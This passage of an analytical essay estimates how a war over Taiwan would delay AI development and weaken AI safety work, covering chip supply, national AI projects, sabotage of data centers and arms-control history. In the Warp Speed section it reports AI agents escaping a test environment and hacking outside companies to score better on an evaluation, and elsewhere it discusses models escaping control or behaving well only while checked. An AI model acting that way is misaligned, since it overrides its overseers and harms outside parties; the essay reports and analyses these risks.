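The row for lost fabs uses the earlier estimates of how chip production would recover, and assumes that American buyers were receiving 18 million H100-equivalents a year before the war. If the stock would instead have kept growing 2.6-fold a year without a war, as in Epoch AI's latest annual figure, a one-year cutoff would cause a delay of 8–10 months and a two-year cutoff a delay of 17–22 months.

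The short blockade causes a delay of more than three months because the fabs might need about another three months to resume exports. Chips already on their way to data centers would make the delay start later but would not shorten it.

A war that spares Taiwan would delay advanced AI only because the government would divert builders and power equipment to other projects. That delay is small enough that a government that wanted AI could more than make up for it.

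### AI research that speeds itself up

The main objection to these projected delays is that the model rules out AI research that accelerates on fixed hardware, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that experiments limit algorithmic progress, so extra research labor, whether from people or AI, can't speed it up much. If AI systems could improve algorithms quickly enough to keep speeding up their own development, a laboratory might reach very advanced AI on the chips it already had.

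Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI development. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found the company improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

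Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers' labor is only one input to algorithms, so the speedup in their work must be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, so Cotra estimates that the speedup is now about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. If AI progress keeps speeding up AI research, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

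The objection to this evidence is that outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

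METR had ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that compute for experiments is a separate use, and that a company has a strong reason to buy more of it when its researchers become more productive. Allowing for this compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, part of what looks like AI improving itself would stop if a war cut off the supply of chips.

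Judgment may be another limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A laboratory short of chips would need good judgment even more, because it would have less compute to spare for failed experiments.

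### What the time-horizon data add

Time horizons have grown faster than the compute model predicts. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record but every 130.8 days since 2023. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold. Compute growth has not sped up in the same way. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. So the proportional relationship that fitted 2019–2025 no longer fits well.

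AI doing research may be one reason for the faster progress, but the timing suggests that it wasn't the first. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures. These models arrived alongside heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer. The forum essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and developers can no longer expand it faster than everything else. The compute model would then become more accurate again, around the time a war might test it.

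The measurements vary in reliability. METR has warned since May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with its older set of tasks, and the November update added much longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more serious problem for the compute model. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but Whitfill and colleagues treat these two tenfold increases as equal.

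A formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli applies to Anthropic, gives a rough estimate of how much self-accelerating research could shorten a wartime delay. In the formula, software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labor, and Cotra's tenfold increase in labor would make software progress 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms accounted for about half of all progress before AI began to help, a laboratory with no new chips would advance at about 1.7 times its earlier pace, compared with 2.2 times if its compute kept growing.

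On those assumptions, a one-year cutoff delays AI by just under three months rather than six to nine. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that AI keeps supplying ten times the labor even as ideas get harder to find, and the AI agents doing that labor also need chips. A delay of three to nine months seems a fair estimate. In both cases the war delays AI, since the same self-improving research would go faster with more chips. War would bring AI sooner only if a government did something that companies wouldn't do in peacetime.

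### How much a national AI project could gain

A government at war could combine the country's chips in one project. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated what the United States could achieve if it did this and spent 0.8% of GDP on AI ($244 billion a year), the same share it once spent on the Apollo program. By the end of 2027, the project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough to carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4 and around two years earlier than otherwise expected. Merging existing resources alone would bring compute scaling forward by about a year, because the largest project would have four to five times as much compute.

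Supporters of the acceleration view can also argue that a merged project would let researchers share methods that each company now keeps secret and stop duplicating experiments. A president could give the project priority for transformers and turbines. Most importantly, chips can now supply research labor by running AI researchers, whereas no government in 1942 could have multiplied its physicists this way. By Greenblatt's formula, a project with 4.5 times the compute of any one laboratory, and therefore 4.5 times as many AI researchers, would make software progress 4.5 times as fast at first. If AI research is close to accelerating by itself, a push of this size could get it there before the loss of Taiwan's chips took effect.

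This argument is strong, but the part about money is out of date. AI companies worldwide already spend several times the Apollo figure each year, and the American stock of chips has nearly reached, a year early, the level that Berg and Ho expected a national project to use. The main thing a government could still add is the merger. Their estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts also looks low. At Colossus 2's power use per H100-equivalent, they would need more than 22 gigawatts, far beyond any single site.

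A year of compute scaling also produces less than a year of AI progress, at least at first. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 4.5 times the training compute would about double the time horizon, and METR measured doubling times of four to seven months. More experiments would add to this gain over time. If the merger multiplied useful experimental compute by 4.5, the model implies an eventual gain of one and a half to two years at recent rates of compute growth. The actual gain would be smaller, because the companies already run many of those experiments separately.

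Berg and Ho allow that a war over Taiwan could deprive the project of hardware. They also say that developers have to test a very large training run with a sequence of smaller ones, and that skipping steps is risky. They suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and human effort than expected.

On these estimates, a merger could probably make up for a one-year cutoff and might make up for a two-year one, but it couldn't replace Taiwan's fabs. The government could also do it only once. In the most favorable case for the view that war speeds up AI, the war spares Taiwan and a merged project might bring advanced AI forward by four to 18 months.

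### What the government would do with the chips

No government could put all 25 million H100-equivalents into one training run. The three sites of around a gigawatt described earlier, Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle, together hold about 3.7 million, or 15% of the American stock, if all three match Colossus 2's density. A government could clear them of other work fairly quickly. If it took all the compute that companies now use for research and development and half of what serves consumers, it would have 10.5 million, or about 40%. But these chips are spread over many sites, and using them all for one run would leave none for the experiments that improve algorithms. A realistic share is perhaps 15–25%, assuming that the government keeps business services running and that training across distant sites works reasonably well.

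Generals might not want a training run. Officials who expect a short war see little point in work that would finish after it, as the stalled German projects showed, and existing models would be more useful to a commander right away.

The opposite argument is that, unlike radar or the atomic bomb, one better AI model improves intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and weapons design at the same time, so officials have less need to choose between frontier research and useful weapons. This seems right for a war that leaders expect to last years. But much of the benefit comes from running the model, so demand for inference would grow as the model improved, and the armed forces would compete with researchers for chips.

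The choice of how much research compute to divert to the armed forces could matter more than a year without Taiwan's chips. If the armed forces took half of the compute now used for research, developers would lose a year of growth at the assumed rate of one doubling per year. Most of the redirected chips would probably run existing models in the first six months.

*Situational Awareness* predicted in chapter IV, "The Project", that Washington would seriously consider a national AI project around 2026 or 2027 even without a major war. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in November 2024. If such a project began in peacetime, there would be less room for a later war to speed up AI development.

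### Sabotage of rival projects

A country that fell behind could also slow its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can already do this. If one of them tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could respond with spying, then cyberattacks on the training run, and, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction," by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and expect it to discourage any state from racing ahead.

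American laboratories seem vulnerable. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that frontier research is open to espionage and sabotage, and judges that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. But a government with that access might choose not to sabotage a rival's training if it could let the rival pay for it and then steal the finished model.

Critics, among them the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, doubt that threats of sabotage would produce a stable balance. A training run is harder to detect than a missile launch because it looks much like any other use of a data center, so a rival might strike too late or in response to a false alarm. The owner could also copy the model's weights to another site. Bombing a data center in Tennessee would be an attack on the American mainland, which could start the war that deterrence was supposed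 to prevent.

That last objection is much weaker once a war has begun. Apart from the loss of new chips, sabotage might then be the most important way that fighting delays AI. Destroying the three gigawatt-scale sites would remove 15% of American compute, which in the model means a delay of about three months. If those sites were running the only national training project, the attack could also wipe out most of a nine-month training run. A government that concentrated its chips to move faster would make such an attack more worthwhile. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* allows that the two sides could sabotage each other enough to delay advanced AI significantly.

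China might also come out ahead. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a war in which Taiwan falls under Chinese control and the American AI boom collapses, leaving China's industry first in the world by 2030. A reader who replied expects war to delay both countries, because trade between them would end and power grids would be attacked. The reader seems more likely to be right about when advanced AI would arrive, since China would have to build on a far smaller stock of chips. But the American lead could still shrink if both countries were delayed.

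### How AI forecasts treat war

Very few forecasters include war explicitly. One exception is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), in which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all human work cheaply, gave each a probability and multiplied them. They put the probability that wars, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would not derail progress at 70%. Their overall result of 0.4% now looks far too low, mainly because they were too pessimistic about algorithms and cost. The 30% chance of a derailing war by 2043 is easier to defend, though a war might only delay AI past that date instead of preventing it.

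Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes the more common approach of not giving war a separate probability. It forecasts that present trends will continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a change in those trends are investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research. A war over Taiwan would be covered only as a possible cause of a chip shortage.

When forecasters include a war, AI is usually the cause. The LessWrong essay on Taiwan notes that in the original *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese leaders consider a blockade or invasion because of the American lead in compute. In another scenario, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI program. The essay argues that China could attack for older reasons, before either government takes advanced AI seriously. The Chinese military wants to be ready for a war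 over Taiwan by 2027, Xi Jinping may want unification in his lifetime, and slower growth and an aging population could make waiting look like a worse option.

This argument was stronger when it was written, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. At the time, some of the people behind *AI 2027* had moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s, which left years for a war to come first. If Cotra's extrapolation is anywhere near right, there is now little time for a war to start before superintelligence arrives.

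### The odds of war and the expected delay

When the essay appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Those odds, which probably exclude blockades, imply roughly 10% a year. Manifold's users bet play money, so they have less reason to correct an exaggerated price, and the essay describes the 22% figure as slightly high. The estimates here therefore use 10% a year as the high case and 3% a year as the low case.

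At those rates, the chance of an invasion before advanced AI is 6–19% if advanced AI is two years away and 26–65% if it is ten years away. People who expect advanced AI soon can therefore reasonably give war little weight, but a forecast for the late 2030s that leaves war out omits one of the largest risks to the trend.

The next table combines the probabilities with the delays above for 2027 to 2029. The chance of a blockade is a guess, and so is the split of the invasion risk between a two-year cutoff and the loss of the fabs.

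| Event in 2027–2029 | Probability | Delay if it happens | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short blockade | 5–10% | 5 months | less than 1 month |
| War with a two-year cutoff | 4–12% | 18 months | 1–2 months |
| War that destroys Taiwan's fabs | 5–15% | 3 years | 2–5 months |
| Total | 14–37% | | 3–8 months |

The total is more likely to be too high than too low, because it assumes that advanced AI has not arrived before the war, that AI research doesn't speed itself up on existing chips, and that no government merges its laboratories. Successful attacks on data centers would raise it.

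There will most probably be no war by 2030 and no delay to advanced AI, but in the worst case the delay is about three years. An average delay of a few months therefore doesn't describe any likely future. A forecast would be more useful if it gave one date for peace and another for a war over Taiwan, with the odds of each.

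## What war would do to AI safety work

A war that delayed advanced AI would make it safer only if researchers could use the extra time. War would probably improve the security of AI models, but it would weaken independent testing, limits on military use and agreements with China. In a talk, Tse (2018) compared great-power conflict to tobacco, which contributes to many diseases. War could likewise raise the risk from AI in several ways.

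| Part of safety work | What it involves | Likely effect of a long war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | Getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend, and detecting when they don't | Depends on how many people and chips it keeps |
| Testing before release | Measuring dangerous abilities and behavior, partly by outsiders | More tests of military usefulness, fewer by outsiders |
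| Security of model weights | Preventing the theft of a trained model | Better |
| Limits on military use | Rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance | Weaker |
| Agreements between states | Shared rules, warnings and inspections | Much weaker until the fighting ends |

The last column gives rough judgments for a war lasting a year or more. The clearest concerns limits on military use, which were under pressure even in peacetime. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist similar demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Fewer would probably sign during a war.

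### Why war might make AI more dangerous

War could harm AI safety work because countries that fear losing have more reason to put speed first. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* argues that rivalry between great powers leads governments to race, become paranoid about each other and build secretive bureaucracies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that racing states might take people out of automated AI research because human oversight slows it down.

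But an AI system that escaped control would endanger the country that built it, so a government that wanted to survive should be careful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this to argue against racing at all: if AI is powerful enough to decide a war, then a race to build it also risks great-power conflict, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. This should persuade leaders who take loss of control seriously. In a war, though, the danger from enemy missiles is certain and the danger from AI is disputed, so many leaders would probably risk losing control of AI to reduce the threat from the enemy.

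Some researchers doubt that faster AI development is harmful. Sarah Kreps, for example, argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that it could make relations between the powers more stable. Even if that is true in peacetime, it would be little help once war had broken out.

Secrecy would also shut out independent testers. Secret programs can still have internal critics. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, and its scientists have long reviewed the work of Los Alamos. Governments could give some independent testers security clearances, but clearances take months, and many testers are foreigners or would refuse secret work. A cleared tester who found a serious problem also couldn't warn the public.

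Alignment researchers and their chips might be moved to urgent military tasks. Some of their work would continue because it makes models more useful. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and became the standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. An army would also want its models to follow instructions. Research on problems that might appear only in much stronger models would be easier to cut, since it would not help the current campaign.

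Finally, talks with the enemy would probably stop. Even in peacetime, China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and arms-control talks in July 2024, over American weapons sales to the island.

Enemies sometimes make deals while fighting. In July 2022, Russia and Ukraine each signed an agreement with Turkey and the United Nations that let Ukrainian grain ships leave the Black Sea. The deal lasted a year. Inspectors could check the ships near Istanbul, and both countries expected to gain from the wider arrangement, which also promised to help Russian food and fertilizer exports. A limit on AI training would be much harder to check, and the side ahead in AI would gain little from it.

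### Why war might make AI safer

The main argument that a war would help AI safety is that a chip shortage would delay advanced AI, leaving more time for safety work. A year without Taiwan's chips might delay it by three to nine months. Some of that time could later be lost, because researchers short of chips would look for methods that needed fewer of them, and those methods would get more out of every new chip once deliveries resumed. AI might then improve unusually fast just after the war, before laboratories had rebuilt their safety teams.

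A government that ran AI development could also protect model weights better than companies do now. It could keep them in guarded buildings with no internet connection, which would make it harder for spies to steal a model and for a model to escape. These measures would not rule out theft. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and strict rules about who could know what, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

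A merger of American laboratories would end the race among them. But by the estimates in the previous section, it might bring advanced AI forward by four to 18 months, which could cancel out the entire delay caused by the chip shortage. A merger would also leave one large project for an enemy to sabotage, and no competitors with a reason to point out its mistakes.

Armed forces also need reliable systems, so they might pay for careful testing, but the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is a discouraging example. The Navy barely tested it with live warheads before World War II, partly because each torpedo cost about $10,000. In combat it ran too deep and often failed to explode. Crews complained from the start, but the responsible bureau blamed them, and the Navy did not fix all the main defects until the fall of 1943, about 21 months after Pearl Harbor.

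The Navy discovered that its torpedoes were faulty because a failure to explode is easy to notice. But a model that behaved well only while people were checking it would pass ordinary reliability tests. Military demand is therefore likely to improve testing for visible failures more than research on hidden ones.

### Would safety researchers be able to use a delay?

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Researchers can learn far more from current models. But he has in mind a planned slowdown in which safety researchers keep their chips, whereas a war might take chips from them as well.

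A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that advanced AI is two years away in peacetime, and that safety researchers use a fixed share of an American compute stock that doubles every year. Suppose also that a one-year cutoff of Taiwan's chips begins now, and that the stock resumes doubling every year when the cutoff ends. The table compares the total chip time safety researchers would have by the time advanced AI arrives with their peacetime total. The stocks and delays come from the earlier estimates of a one-year cutoff, and the three-month case assumes that AI speeds up its own development.

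| Delay to advanced AI | Stock after the war year | Researchers keep their share | Lose half of it for that year | Lose all of it for that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months | 29 million | +16% | +4% | −9% |
| 6 months | 35 million | +13% | −1% | −15% |
| 3 months | 32 million | −15% | −28% | −41% |

A six-month delay would thus not help this kind of research if the researchers gave up half of their chips for a year. With a delay of only three months, they would be worse off even if they kept their full share, because the country would have used less compute overall by the time AI became dangerous.

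Research that needs people more than chips can gain from a delay more easily, because a six-month delay leaves it ahead if the war takes its researchers away for less than six months. But the AI agents that help those researchers also need chips. On these figures, a wartime government that wanted to benefit from the delay would have to explicitly order that safety researchers' compute be protected, because it would otherwise come under the same pressure as everyone else's.

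### Safety at the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a wartime program that took an extreme risk seriously. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen in the air and set fire to the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, and others kept checking. A report from August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, concluded that hot air would always lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, and recommended more work on the question.

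This check took a few physicists some time with pencil, paper and calculating machines, and it didn't delay the bomb. The project was less careful where caution would have cost time or secrecy:

| Hazard | What the project did |
| --- | --- |
| Fallout from the first test | Kept trucks ready for an evacuation but didn't warn residents, who heard afterwards that an ammunition store had exploded |
| Radioactive iodine at Hanford | Processed reactor fuel early and released hundreds of thousands of curies by 1947 |
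| Plutonium in the body | Paid for research in which doctors injected hospital patients with it, almost always without their informed consent |

Hanford is the clearest example of trading safety for speed. Storing the fuel for a few more weeks would have let most of its radioactive iodine decay, since the iodine loses half its strength every eight days, but the bomb makers wanted the plutonium sooner.

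Secrecy also created dangers at Oak Ridge, where workers stored uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed this on a visit, and Richard Feynman went there to explain the danger. By Feynman's account, the Army let him do this only after he delivered a message from Oppenheimer that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

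The pace of the Manhattan Project didn't slow when the original reason for it disappeared, either. By late 1944, American intelligence officers had evidence that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

A wartime AI project would probably also examine a risk that could kill its own leaders, if doing so took few chips and little time. But nobody can calculate from known laws whether a new model will escape control, the way Bethe could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Researchers have to train the model and study it, which takes chips and time. Even good physicists can leave something out of a calculation. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly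 react.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine program, is a better model for moving fast without skipping tests. The government announced it in May 2020 and committed more than $10 billion. Companies normally wait for trial results before they build up production, but Warp Speed paid them to make doses while the trials were still running. The government accepted that if a vaccine failed, it would lose its money and throw the doses away.

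The trials remained large, and Moderna's had about 30,000 participants. The Food and Drug Administration wanted at least half of participants followed for two months after their last dose, and it published that standard in October over White House objections. When a participant in AstraZeneca's trial fell ill in September, the American part of the trial stopped for about six weeks. Even so, the first vaccine was authorized on December 11, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

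It helped that the regulator was separate from the program and that the companies expected to lose public trust if they cut corners. Russia had a similar incentive to hurry, but it approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial began. So a government can still choose whether to skip tests in an emergency.

An AI program could copy part of this approach. Builders can finish a data center while testers examine the model that will run in it, and the government can pay for chips that will stand idle if the model fails. But a model has to run to be tested, so it could do harm during testing in a way that a stored vaccine can't. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as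 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Testing a model while development continues would therefore be safe only if the laboratory could contain the model and didn't use it to build the next one before testing was finished.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

On July 28, a week after that disclosure, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI supported the statement, saying AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world has to control the pace.

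War could give governments some of those tools. A government that allocated chips under the Defense Production Act would know who had them and could decide who could start a large training run. That would solve the problem Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but fears doing so alone. But a government at war would more likely use these powers to speed up its chosen project.

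Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five parts, and war would affect the parts differently.

| Part of the November plan | Likely fate in a long war |
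| --- | --- |
| Risk assessments | Continue in secret |
| Testing and audits | Continue, mostly by government staff |
| Evaluators inside companies | Continue only for people with clearances |
| Limits on AI building better AI | Suspended or full of exceptions |
| A controlled pace for the whole frontier | Abandoned unless the enemy also slows down |

The limit on self-improvement would be hard to defend in wartime. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. In a war of three to eight months, the length of RAND's scenarios, that wait would take up between a quarter of the war and all of it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A government might tolerate a 14-day wait because it would take up only 6–15% of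 such a war.

Amodei's own reasoning would also make the plan fragile. In the November essay, he rejects a pause partly because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a war with China, many officials would apply the same argument to any slowdown. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic has also said that a credible slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had, but no country at war would let enemy inspectors into its data centers.

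The plan might not become law even in peacetime. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But if Congress passed it before a war, the evaluators would already be in place, and some might have clearances. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) argues that without such groundwork, coordination will either come too late or have to use much worse methods. A war would make that warning more pressing, since nobody would set up a new inspection system during one.

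### American and Chinese talks on AI

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in their name for the technology, which Washington calls "super intelligence" and Beijing calls "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

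In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

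The agreement is more than the two countries had before, but it would do little to restrain them in a war. Bessent spoke at one point of any military decision and at others only of major operations, so it isn't clear whether the agreement covers a single drone that chooses its own target. Ukraine's experience suggests that the pressure for autonomy would be greatest in such drones. Bessent mentioned no inspections in his account of the agreement. Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global AI rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

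The incident channel would be the most useful part to preserve. If an AI system escaped and began attacking networks during a war, the other side would probably think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning might prevent retaliation. But the warning would also reveal a weakness, and the other side might suspect a trick. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the summit, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

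China has also left such lines unanswered. Its defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already thought the improvement in relations was fragile, partly because Washington had just tightened controls on AI chips.

### What the Cold War suggests about agreements

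The United States and the Soviet Union made several arms-control agreements while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. The best-known early ones followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963 and signed a treaty that August banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

That record is encouraging about rivals, but it is weaker evidence about countries at war with each other, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other in a large open war. They could negotiate while only one of them was openly fighting. In May 1972, Nixon signed the first agreement limiting long-range missiles less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet ships used. But fighting by either power often damaged arms control. After the Soviet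 invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the next missile treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last remaining missile treaty between the two countries, a year after invading Ukraine.

Agreement can also come after an open war. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925, after it had caused about a million casualties in the First World War. The main powers in Europe then refrained from using it on the battlefield in the Second World War, mostly because they feared retaliation. An AI treaty signed only after a catastrophe might come too late.

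Verification made a large difference in past arms control. Satellites could count missile silos, and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles added inspectors on the ground. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. AI is somewhere between these cases, since satellites can find a large data center but can't show what it is computing.

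80,000 Hours' *Great power war* argues that better international cooperation could make several dangerous technologies safer at once. The nuclear test ban suggests that this work has to happen before a crisis. Negotiators had been discussing the ban since 1958, so by the time the Cuban missile crisis frightened their leaders, they had worked through most of the technical arguments. American and Chinese officials have only begun to do the same for AI. If they stopped now and a war followed, they would have no draft treaty to return to afterward.
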